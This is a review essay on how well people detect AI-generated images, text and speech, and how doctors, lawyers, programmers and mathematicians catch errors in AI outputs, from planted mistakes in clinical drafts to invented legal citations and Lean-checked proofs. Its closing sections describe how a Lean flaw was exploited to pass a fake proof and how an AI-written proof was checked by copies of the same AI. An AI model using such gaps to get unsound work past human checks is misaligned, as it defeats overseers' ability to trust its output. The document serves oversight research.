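Detection can depend more on the generator than on the viewer's experience. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, gastroenterologists recognised nearly every picture from CycleGAN, an older kind of generator, as AI-generated, but took more than three quarters of those from a diffusion model for real or lightly edited photographs. Their level of experience made little difference.

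### Lecturers, clinicians and surgeons reading text

Written work from a reader's own profession is harder still. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026, many of which tested professionals on the kinds of text they read at work. A selection:

| Readers | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 63 university lecturers | Excerpts resembling German theses | Recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones |
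| 60 student teachers | School essays | 49.9% correct |
| 17 medical school admissions readers | Personal statements | 56% correct |
| 20 oral and facial surgeons | Full-length research papers | 54% correct |
| 45 psychologists and psychotherapists | Advice on mental health | Could not tell AI from expert advice |
| 20 university English teachers | Translations from English into Arabic | Recognised 28% of machine translations |
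| Two raters of physiotherapy applicants | Personal statements | 97% and 99% correct |

The lecturers could tell AI-generated work from students' own writing slightly better than chance, with a d′ of about 0.5, but not well enough to act on their judgments. At that level, a lecturer would wrongly suspect more than a third of the students who had written their own work.

Knowing the subject is little help in detecting generated prose of this kind. A language model is trained on many essays, abstracts and application letters, and it follows their conventions at least as well as most people do. Competent advice about anxiety contains nothing that a psychologist would call wrong, so an essay or a letter of advice seldom contains a clue like white paint over a dark patch. Skill with language does not make up for this, as the writers and editors among Russell and colleagues' non-experts showed.

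The English teachers did worse than chance, so they must have relied on a mistaken idea of what machine translation looks like. They may have expected it to be clumsy.

The two physiotherapy raters are the striking exception, scoring about 40 points higher than the medical school readers. Both groups read personal statements, so the type of text cannot explain the difference. The physiotherapy raters may have known chatbots better, or the generated statements they read may have come from very similar prompts, in which case repeated phrases would have made them easier to identify. A weaker exception is more relevant to subject knowledge. Five medical readers were right on 78% of reports on scans of the lower spine, and non-specialists had the most difficulty with the AI-written ones. Unlike application letters, these reports contain technical details that a specialist can check for plausibility.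 Ramos also lists two expert poets who identified a generated poem, but two correct answers could easily be luck.

Ramos concludes that people in general do not reliably beat chance. This conclusion is too pessimistic, partly because Ramos calculates each confidence interval from the number of readers and ignores how many texts each one judged. By this method, even the two physiotherapy raters' scores are compatible with guessing, although both raters plainly could detect generated text. Counting only readers is a sensible precaution against generalising from two people to a whole profession, but it cannot show whether those two have the skill.

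### Voices and music

Phoneticians and forensic voice examiners know how formants and breathing normally sound, which ought to help them detect synthetic speech. Ramos's review contains no evidence on whether it does, because all three of its voice studies tested ordinary listeners.

Ordinary listeners did fairly well in one of the three studies, in which 36 native Korean speakers identified the type of voice in 75% of trials. The speech evidently still contained cues that untrained listeners could use, and trained listeners might find more.

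The review doesn't cover music. By analogy with the artists, a guitarist might notice a chord that no hand could play, but wouldn't have that clue in a generated song made of ordinary chords.

### Photographs offered as evidence

*Can You Trust What You See?* provides a baseline for how well people judge photographs of everyday damage, which courts and insurers receive in large numbers. The researchers paired 200 real pictures of things such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts with 1,200 synthetic counterparts from six recent generators. They recruited 136 adults without requiring forensic training, and each judged ten real and ten synthetic pictures. Participants correctly identified 65% of the synthetic pictures and wrongly flagged 36% of the real ones as synthetic.

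Hit rates ranged from 93% for Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus to 48.5% for Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Participants also wrongly flagged 36% of real photographs, so they flagged the Google model's pictures about 13 percentage points more often than real ones. This gives a d′ of roughly 0.3, which is slight but above zero. The researchers describe the 48.5% hit rate as indistinguishable from chance, but they compare it with 50% when they should compare it with the 36% false-alarm rate.

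The subject of a photograph affected how suspicious people were more than how well they could tell real from fake. They judged 51% of real receipts to be fake and missed 29% of synthetic ones. For pictures of damaged electronics, they judged 31% of the real ones to be fake and missed 43% of the synthetic ones. These rates give a d′ (ability to tell real from fake) of about 0.5 for receipts and 0.7 for electronics, and a c (response bias, where negative values mean a tendency to answer "fake") of about −0.3 for receipts and 0.2 for electronics.

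The experiment had no group of lawyers, judges or forensic specialists, so it cannot show whether they would do better. Legal training seems unlikely to help much, because it does not teach anyone how metal bends or how a plant disease spreads across a leaf. A mechanic would be the relevant expert for the car, and a botanist for the leaf. A mechanic might notice a dent that no collision could cause. But a generator can also add an ordinary dent to a photo of a car that was never in an accident, and the mechanic would have to inspect the car itself to discover that the dent is fake.

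## What explanation, training and practice add

Builders, heavy chatbot users and artists differ from other people in more than what they know, so comparing them with laypeople cannot show where their skill comes from. Experiments that teach participants can come closer, because researchers decide who learns what. None of the experiments below taught anyone to build a model, and all of them used still pictures, mostly of faces. But they do show which parts of a builder's knowledge a layperson can learn quickly and use.

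### Explaining how a generator works

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) ran the most direct test of explanation in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*. They randomly gave 1,112 Americans one of five short lessons or none, then asked them to judge 15 pictures, ten of them generated. One lesson was a paragraph explaining that image generators convert millions of example pictures into representations that mean nothing to humans, learn from these what people, objects and places look like, and make new pictures from written prompts.

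The other four lessons were about generated pictures themselves:

- Written tips described five kinds of fault, such as merged fingers and impossible shadows.
- Illustrated tips added a generated picture for each fault and a sentence saying where to look.
- A game had people find the faults in the same pictures against the clock.
- Feedback practice had people judge the same five pictures and five photographs, and told them only whether each answer was right.

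Geissler and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 561 other people. The d′ values here come from the average rates in each group.

| Lesson | Hits / false alarms | d′ | Repeat: hits / false alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% / 16% | 1.28 | 68% / 17% | 1.45 |
| How generators work | 64% / 16% | 1.37 | 72% / 20% | 1.43 |
| Written tips | 69% / 17% | 1.44 | 80% / 22% | 1.59 |
| Illustrated tips | 74% / 20% | 1.49 | 81% / 17% | 1.84 |
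| Game | 66% / 19% | 1.30 | 78% / 25% | 1.43 |
| Feedback practice | 60% / 16% | 1.26 | 69% / 15% | 1.54 |

People who read the explanatory paragraph caught about three percentage points more of the generated pictures in both the main experiment and the repeat, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the repeat, they also wrongly flagged more photographs. The main experiment could reliably detect only gains of about seven points or more, so the paragraph may have helped slightly.

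The paragraph also left out much of what a builder knows. It did not mention that generators make mistakes, which mistakes they make, or why. A builder could at least have told people to check the number of fingers. The result is therefore evidence that a general understanding of generators is not enough, but it does not show whether a proper technical course would help.

### Pointing out the faults

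Illustrated tips worked best, raising the hit rate by 13 points in both experiments. In the main experiment, part of that gain probably came from greater suspicion, since false alarms also rose by four points. In the repeat experiment, false alarms did not rise, and d′ went up by about 0.4.

Some of the lessons tested by Geissler and colleagues may have made people more sceptical of real photographs, although the researchers conclude otherwise. For the illustrated tips, the main experiment was compatible with anything from a one-point improvement on real photographs to a nine-point loss. In the repeat, the game raised hits by nine points and false alarms by eight, and d′ was no higher than without a lesson, so the players had only become more willing to call pictures fake.

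Written advice has had mixed results. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2023). One group saw labelled examples of generated faces, a second read about typical faults, and a third read the same advice and got reminders during the test. All three scored about 60%, against 51% for people with no lesson, and the differences were not statistically significant. The advice may still have helped, because the nine-point gap is larger than the gain from written tips in Geissler and colleagues' main experiment, which had more participants and where the gain was significant.

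### Feedback without explanation

The illustrated tips and the feedback practice used the same five generated pictures, so comparing them shows what pointing out the faults adds. People who were shown the faults caught 13 points more than the untrained group. People who were told only whether their answers were right gained nothing in the main experiment. They still finished with the highest average confidence of any group, 74 out of 100 compared with 68 for the untrained group, although this difference could be due to chance.

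Ten pictures may be too few to learn from, but a longer series did not help either in an experiment by Nightingale and Farid (2022), as *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces* (Chen, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes it. Participants did not improve over 128 faces, even though they got the answer after each one. Those who had first seen examples of typical faults scored about ten points higher throughout. The players in Müller and Choong's speech game did seem to improve with practice, so feedback may work better for voices.

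### Seeing real and generated faces together

Chen and colleagues' experiment compared two lessons. In the first, people read about three kinds of fault in generated faces (odd accessories, blotchy skin and distorted backgrounds), with enlarged examples. In the second, they pressed one button to see three real faces and another to see a generated face supposedly based on them, and repeated this eight times in a session. Kamali and colleagues describe the second lesson as showing how faces are generated, but it contained no technical explanation.

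The real faces were chosen at random from those that matched the generated one in sex, race or both. StyleGAN, which made the generated faces, starts from random numbers, not from three particular photographs. The lesson was therefore misleading about how the faces were made, and any benefit must have come from seeing real and generated faces together.

The 237 participants took one lesson or both. They judged 32 faces before training, 32 more after the first session and another 32 after the second. Across all groups, the hit rate rose from 52% to 71% after one session, and the false-alarm rate rose from 36% to 41%. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4 before training and 0.8 after, so people became better at telling the faces apart but also more suspicious. The second session brought no further gain.

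The two lessons did not differ significantly in how much they raised the hit rate. Their effects on real faces seemed to diverge with repetition:

| Lesson | Real faces recognised after one session | After two sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Faults pointed out | 59.1% | 54.0% |
| Real and generated faces shown | 56.9% | 56.0% |
| Both | 61.7% | 60.5% |

The fault lesson did the most harm to people who had scored best before training. The share of real faces they recognised fell from 76% to 54%, while among the best scorers in the second lesson it fell from 78% to 72%. People selected for a high first score tend to do worse the next time, but that applies to both groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fault lesson made people suspicious of real faces because it showed only generated ones.

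More than half of the people who only saw real and generated faces together later named at least one fault taught in the other lesson, so they had found it themselves. They had more trouble with faces that had few obvious faults. The published averages imply that the share of StyleGAN2 faces they detected rose from 36% to about 51%, while the share for people who took both lessons rose from 38% to about 61%.

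Chen and colleagues had no untrained group, so practice could explain some of the improvement. It probably does not explain much, because Geissler and colleagues found that taking their test once did not by itself raise scores two weeks later.

### A half-hour lesson for intelligence analysts

The 32 analysts Kamali and colleagues tested had a more thorough lesson. An expert spent 30 minutes taking them through 50 generated pictures and seven photographs, using the same five categories of fault as Geissler and colleagues' tips. The photographs had ordinary defects, such as compression marks and uneven focus, to show the analysts that a flaw alone does not make a picture fake. The expert also warned them against relying on any single clue.

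Each analyst judged 40 pictures before the lesson and 40 after it. One group saw set A first and set B second, and the other group did the reverse. This makes it possible to compare accuracy on the same pictures with and without the lesson:

| Pictures | Without the lesson | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 72% | 78% |
| Set B | 68% | 73% |

The lesson therefore raised accuracy by five or six percentage points. Kamali and colleagues report larger gains, of 9 points overall and 14.2 points on real photographs, but they calculated these by subtracting one group's before-and-after change from the other's. Both groups had taken the lesson, so the subtraction cancels its effect and leaves differences between the two sets of pictures. When each set is compared with itself, the analysts caught about eight points more of the generated pictures after the lesson and wrongly flagged about three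 points fewer of the photographs.

Kamali and colleagues' separate signal detection analysis averages over the two groups, which avoids the problem. In that analysis, d′ rose by 0.36, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and responses shifted slightly towards flagging pictures as generated (c changed by −0.12). These results fit a gain mainly on generated pictures and would be hard to reconcile with a gain mainly on real photographs. The same subtraction produced a reported gain of 40 points on portraits and a loss of 12 on full-length pictures, but these figures probably reflect which pictures were in each set more than any real change in performance.

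The corrected gain is smaller but still valuable, because the analysts caught more fakes without mistaking more real photographs for fakes. The flawed photographs in the lesson may explain this, although nobody has tested the same lesson without them.

Experience with generative AI made little difference beforehand. Analysts who rarely used it scored 68.4%, occasional users 73.0% and frequent users 72.4%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Daily users wrongly flagged 18.5% of the photographs, compared with 40.5% for those who rarely used AI. Since overall accuracy was similar, the daily users presumably also missed more generated pictures, so they may have been more reluctant to flag pictures rather than better at recognizing generated ones.

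The lesson raised accuracy by about 7 points among frequent AI users and 3 among those who rarely used AI. It also seemed to help analysts with no forensic experience (9 points) more than those with over a year of it (2 points). The subgroups are so small that either pattern could easily disappear if the study were repeated.

The analysts' written comments became more specific after the lesson. Instead of "something looks off", one noted that chair seats "don't levitate, usually". Analysts reasoned about the generating process, for example by guessing at the prompt, in only seven of the 115 later comments. Most of the analysts who explained themselves were looking for faults in the picture, as the expert had taught them to.

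### Natural ability

Gray and colleagues tested whether "super-recognisers", people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, are also good at detecting generated ones. They also tested a five-minute lesson that showed six generated faces with the faults pointed out (one had a "middle tooth"), had participants make ten practice judgements with feedback, and then showed the examples again. Each participant took the test either with or without the lesson.

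| | Hit rate without lesson | d′ | Hit rate with lesson | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 0.02 | 64% | 0.74 |
| Ordinary participants | 31% | −0.49 | 51% | −0.07 |

A negative d′ means that people called real faces fake more often than they called generated faces fake. Untrained ordinary participants did this, so they performed worse than chance. The five-minute lesson raised their hit rate by 20 points but brought their overall performance only up to chance, roughly level with untrained super-recognisers. Trained super-recognisers did much better than both groups, though the published d′ and c values imply that their false-alarm rate stayed at about 37%.

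Participants were not randomly assigned to receive the lesson, so this comparison is weaker than Geissler and colleagues'. The trained groups also spent nearly twice as long on each face, so the lesson may have worked partly by making people look more carefully. The lesson combined examples with feedback, so the comparison cannot show which of them helped, though the other experiments suggest it was the examples.

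The lesson helped both groups by a similar amount. Gray and colleagues think super-recognisers use clues other than badly drawn teeth and hair, because they would probably have gained less if they had already been looking for those. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) reports a later study that supports this view, in which super-recognisers seemed to pick up on how unusually average generated faces are.

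Researchers at the Australian National University (ANU) have tried teaching this clue directly. According to ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, they drew participants' attention to six overall qualities of a face, including symmetry, proportion and attractiveness, which untrained viewers often take as signs of a real person. All the participants improved, and a Canadian team replicated the result.

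Explaining how the technology works could help people spot generated faces. Scientific American attributes the blandness of these faces to the way models learn patterns shared across millions of pictures, which pulls new faces towards a typical one. A builder who understood this could predict that a perfectly balanced face is suspicious, but a viewer can learn to look for such faces without knowing the theory.

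### Lessons for one generator or for all

A builder usually knows one family of models best. The nearest thing to teaching such knowledge is an experiment by Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*. They assigned each of 524 people to faces from one of five generators. Some participants had a general lesson on the faults of all five, consisting of a five-minute video and ten practice questions. Others had a shorter lesson on the one generator whose faces they would see. Accuracy on single faces, before and after, was as follows:

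| Generator | General lesson | Lesson on that generator |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

The general lesson did not help people tell GPT-5's faces from real ones, and it made them worse at telling Stable Diffusion 3.5's faces from real ones. It covered mismatched glasses and malformed teeth, which are common in faces from older generators but which the researchers did not find in a sample from these two. After the lesson, people mistook more real photographs for generated ones, perhaps because they saw these faults where there were none. In the specific lessons, people learned to look for an overly perfect style instead, and false alarms did not rise significantly.

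Knowing what a generator's outputs tend to look like can therefore help a great deal, and builders may have this advantage with their own models. But to use the specific lesson, a viewer must already know which generator to suspect, and someone checking a profile picture does not. Guo and colleagues also tested each person on only one generator, so their results cannot show how people trained on GPT-5 would do with faces from elsewhere. The failure of the general lesson suggests that looking for the wrong generator's faults can be worse than having no lesson.

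### New generators and fading memories

In Chen and colleagues' study, what people learned from one generator's faces seems to have carried over almost completely to another's. All the training faces came from StyleGAN3, but half of the generated test faces came from StyleGAN2. The published averages imply that the hit rate rose from 36% to 59% for StyleGAN2 and from 68% to 84% for StyleGAN3. Allowing for the extra false alarms, d′ rose by about 0.4 in both cases. Chen and colleagues conclude that the skill transferred poorly, because people still caught far fewer StyleGAN2 faces after training, but that gap existed before training. The test is limited because the two generators are closely related and were trained on the same collection of photographs.

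Geissler and colleagues' illustrated tips also still helped people when the generator changed. Most of the example pictures came from DALL·E 3, while the test included pictures from Midjourney and fakes that had circulated widely online. The ANU team has so far tested its method only on StyleGAN faces.

Evidence on how long the benefit lasts is mixed. In Geissler and colleagues' main experiment, people who had seen the illustrated tips caught five percentage points more of the generated pictures than the untrained group two weeks later, but the difference was no longer significant. In the repeat, the two-week difference was nine points and significant. Guo and colleagues found no significant decline after five months among the 342 people who came back. Their follow-up reused the pictures from the earlier test, but accuracy on new pictures was similar. They had no untrained group for comparison,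 and the people who returned may be those who found the task interesting.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Guo and colleagues' participants had a video and practice questions with explanations, which may have been easier to remember than five tips read once. But the follow-up used the same generators as the original lesson. None of these experiments tested people on a generator released after their training, a situation an overseer would soon face.

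## Domain experts looking for errors in AI outputs

The lessons in those experiments taught people to recognise generated pictures, which would not help anyone notice errors in a generated medical report. Overseers mostly need to be able to notice such errors. For example, a doctor who opens a drafted reply to a patient already knows that a model wrote it and has to decide whether it is safe to send.

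### Why the two abilities come apart

Traces of AI generation are in the item itself, but people can often find an error only by comparing the item with something else. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records. One AI summary mentioned a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". Doctors often raise a dose for that reason, so the sentence looks plausible. A clinician found the mistake by checking the full record, which showed that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the first one, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test. Without the record, a reader could not have found the error by knowing about language models or diabetes.

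Recognising a text as AI-written may also not indicate whether it is accurate. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment in which 49 health workers judged 20 replies to patients, half written by GPT-3.5 or a similar model and half by doctors. They recognised 73% of the GPT replies but mistook half of the doctors' replies for AI, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. The two kinds did not differ significantly in accuracy, so even identifying the origin of every reply would not have shown which ones were wrong. Subject experts can also be unable to judge origin, like the pathologists who graded synthetic tumours consistently but could not tell them from real ones.

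Errors at work are usually rarer than fakes in detection experiments, where often half the items are generated. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error and that the reviewer has a d′ of 1.68, like the even-handed reviewer in the first section. With a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, the reviewer would flag 212 drafts to catch 16 errors. Few clinics would tolerate that, so the reviewer learns to flag fewer drafts. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the reviewer flags about 27 drafts and catches only seven of the 20 errors. A reviewer can therefore miss most errors at work without becoming worse at recognising them.

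Experiments rarely reproduce how uncommon errors are in practice. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, three radiologists searched 300 reports that all contained at least one error. They did not have the scans, so they could notice if a report mentioned the left knee in one sentence and the right knee in the next, but not if it left out a fracture.

### Doctors reviewing AI drafts

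In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues had primary-care doctors review AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. Primary-care doctors answer such messages as part of their job, so a lack of medical knowledge probably explains few of the misses. More likely, the doctors missed errors because approving a finished reply takes less thought than writing one. Someone who reads a draft to see whether it sounds acceptable may never recall the fact that contradicts it.

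The doctors caught missing information about as often as false statements, but AI reviewers were better at catching false statements. Fox and colleagues edited notes from medical consultations, removing a fact from some and adding or altering one in others. They then had language models score each faulty note and its original. Guessing would give the faulty note the lower score 50% of the time. Across eight designs of AI reviewer, the faulty note got the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when it contained something false, but only 50% to 63% of the time when something was missing.

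Fox and colleagues warn that patient messages and consultation notes are too different for a firm comparison between doctors and models. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, suggests that clinicians may also find omissions particularly difficult, because they have to notice what is missing. A short reply to one question may give a doctor fewer things to forget than a long note does.

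Human review can work much better than it did in the simulation. According to *For the record*, it cut the share of speech-recognition notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, which are easier to notice than a fluent falsehood. A doctor who conducted the consultation also remembers some of it, which should help them catch errors about what took place. Fox and colleagues describe an audit of 565 notes by three commercial AI scribes, two of which recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. The doctor who took the call would know at once that there was no examination, but a colleague reading the note a month later would not.

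### Wrong advice and years of experience

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of how well doctors judge a model's diagnostic advice while forming their own diagnosis. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine recommends. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

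Doctors given sound recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some faulty ones averaged 73.3%. The second average includes three cases with sound advice. If the doctors did as well on those as the other group, they averaged only about 62% on the cases with faulty advice. The same calculation for correct first-choice diagnoses also gives about 62%, compared with 90.5% in the other group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably larger.

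The trial does not show how much of this loss came from doctors deferring to wrong advice. The comparison group received correct advice, so some of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice. A group with no AI would have separated the two effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that included such a baseline, and wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below it. The Pakistani trial also had no group of doctors without AI training, so it cannot show whether the 20-hour course reduced the harm from wrong advice, only that the course did not prevent it.

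Experience gives some protection against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
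|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well with good suggestions, but with bad ones the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Years of practice did not help radiologists spot fake X-rays, but practice does give them an idea of the right rating, which they need to notice a wrong one. Even the most experienced group was sometimes misled by the suggestions, and its accuracy was 37 points lower with bad suggestions than with good ones. Because nobody rated the mammograms unaided, part of this drop may reflect harder images or the loss of good advice, as in the Pakistani trial.

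Radiologists do far better when finding errors is the whole task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues in which readers searched 200 reports seeded with omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, while residents (who are still in training) and attending radiologists caught 80.0%. Experience also helped, though much less than in the mammogram experiment. Spelling mistakes and contradictions are visible in the text, and the reports were not presented as recommendations that readers had to resist. The errors were also the kind people make, so the scores may not apply to fluent reports in which a model has invented a finding.

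Participants in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, a study of AI-assisted student writing, caught an average of only 54% of 12 planted errors. The 639 participants were looking for fabricated citations, logical fallacies and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, which all take more work to find than a misspelled word.

### Programmers reviewing code

Code is easier to check than a diagnosis because a programmer can run it. Crashes and failed tests expose many errors even when the programmer doesn't suspect any. But a test works only if its author knew the right result.

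There is less evidence on experienced programmers than on doctors, and the largest recent experiment involves students. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* analyses 2,636 sessions in which students worked with AI-generated code, some of it containing small bugs that the researchers had injected. The students received feedback along with the buggy code, as a programmer would from a test. The study therefore mainly examines how people repair code they have reason to distrust, and provides less evidence on whether they would have noticed the bugs unprompted.

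*The Specification as Quality Gate* used AI models as reviewers, so its scores don't measure how well people find bugs, but its two sets of bugs show what kinds of knowledge a reviewer needs. Each set had five short Python functions with one bug each. The first set contained textbook mistakes, such as a search that stops one step too early or a calendar that gets leap years wrong at the turn of a century. Any competent programmer could find these by reading the code.

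In the second set, the code was wrong only by the conventions of another field. One function called for maintenance on an aircraft part only after the part had reached its limits on both flying hours and number of flights, when reaching either limit should have been enough. Another calculated a tax bill by applying one rate to the whole income, when the tax charged higher rates on higher portions of it. The AI reviewers' detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how many clues the code contained. The tax bug was fairly easy to detect because the arithmetic itself looked suspicious.

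A programmer who knew no aviation would see nothing wrong with the maintenance function. An aircraft engineer would know the rule but might not be able to read the code. A written specification solves this problem because the programmer can check the code against it line by line, and the engineer can confirm that it states the rule correctly. Part of the domain expert's work is then to write down in advance what a correct output would be, instead of reviewing the output afterward.

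### Citations, in medicine and in court

AI developers often add citations so that readers can check an answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how doctors use such citations. Their program, CORA, searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The 46 participants, all working in dermatology, answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could change their own. The researchers used errors that CORA made itself instead of planting any.

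The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Of these, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

These doctors had the knowledge to detect the error, since they had just given the right answer themselves. It was also reasonable to trust a source that seemed to support CORA. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors judged a citation supportive, compared with 66% of the other questions. Trusting such sources misleads doctors in the minority of cases where a source looks relevant but does not justify the conclusion. The numbers are small, and the causation could be reversed, because doctors whom CORA's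 answer had already persuaded may have read its sources more generously.

Lawyers face a simpler version of the problem, because anyone with a legal database can check in a minute or two whether a cited case exists. Yet lawyers keep filing citations that a model invented. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, tracks decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on such material. It listed 149 cases on 9 June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The legal technology vendor Vaquill reports that the list had 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. The list grew by almost three cases a day in the first period and five a day in the second.

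The count covers only cases that somebody caught and a court then addressed. It omits invented citations that both the opposing lawyer and the judge overlooked, and those that a lawyer caught and deleted before filing. The total therefore cannot show what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented citations, or how often lawyers miss them. Part of the growth may come from wider use of chatbots, or from Charlotin finding more existing decisions.

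Some people on the list were not lawyers and had represented themselves in court. To find out which law firms were responsible in 2025, Stanford CIS filtered the American entries and found 114 cases that involved lawyers, federal defenders or paralegals. People without a lawyer have a better excuse. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* notes that they often lack access to the published collections of judgments, and suggests that courts provide it for free.

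Newer models have not reliably solved the problem of invented citations. *Legal Hallucination*, the full study behind the Princeton post, tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 legal drafting requests. It reports that GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced, invented citations significantly more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

Legal training does not enable lawyers to recognise a fictitious case by its name, because no lawyer knows every real one, but it does teach them to look cases up. The lawyers on Charlotin's list did not do this, or did it carelessly. Some may have been short of time. Others may have taken a correctly formatted citation as evidence that a person or some software had already checked it.

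### Checking AI mathematics

Unlike most AI outputs, a mathematical proof contains everything a qualified reader needs to check it. The reader can judge whether each step follows from earlier ones without consulting an outside source such as a patient record or legal database.

In 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points in a plane. Mathematicians had believed that points arranged in a kind of square grid were essentially the best possible. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with substantially more such pairs. OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the proof before announcing it. Nine mathematicians then published a shorter version, which they had verified themselves, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom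 and colleagues, 2026).

Besides looking for mistakes, the nine traced the argument's main ideas to earlier work by Ellenberg and Venkatesh and by Golod and Shafarevich, and rewrote the argument so that other people could follow it. Golod and Shafarevich's work belongs to algebra and number theory, so a specialist in arrangements of points might not have been able to check the proof alone. Checking it required subject knowledge, and a reader without that knowledge could have missed any errors even after a year of study.

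A proof assistant automates most of this checking. The one mathematicians now use most for AI proofs is Lean. The author writes the definitions and the theorem in a formal language, then writes a proof that breaks the argument into small logical steps. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the results already proved. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof, however long the argument is or persuasive it sounds.

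In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI system's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as a paper with a Lean proof. The hypothesis was that every method of solving 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for the variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them.

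The expert still has to read the theorem. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but cannot check whether that statement means what the announcement says. If the formal definition of running time left out some of the work an algorithm does, Lean would accept a correct proof of something much easier. To notice this, a reader needs to understand computational complexity and the formal language, but only has to read the definitions and the final statement, which are usually a tiny part of the whole.

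Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's formal theorem is weaker than the result in its announcement. People therefore have to check whatever the announcement adds by reading the printed argument, although the difference does not cast doubt on the formal theorem itself. Anthropic stated in its paper that "AI models, not a mechanical check" compared its Lean proof with the printed version. Lean cannot make this comparison, and a model that misunderstood the theorem when writing the proof might misunderstand it again when checking.

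Experts also need to know what a formal proof assumes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm exploited a flaw in Lean to get a very short "proof" of a theorem whose real proof is long. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and this list included an extra one, added by a command that lets compiled code settle a step. Accepting the proof therefore means trusting the compiler as well as Lean's kernel. A reader who checked the list would have had reason to be suspicious. Lean's developers merged a fix for the main fault about three hours after the report and dealt with the rest within five days.

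### Knowledge, time or a means of checking

Having a way to check the output seems to matter most. Without the patient's record, even a medical expert with unlimited time could not have discovered that the reason for the diabetes dose was invented. A handful of people can rely on a proof that would take them months to read if Lean has checked it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to corroborate, so difficult checks lead to misplaced trust as well as missed errors.

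The check has to be independent of the model, though. CORA's citations let doctors check its answers, but they led some doctors away from the right answer because the program had selected the sources. Doctors who searched the guidelines themselves would have been less likely to see only passages that seemed to fit CORA's conclusion.

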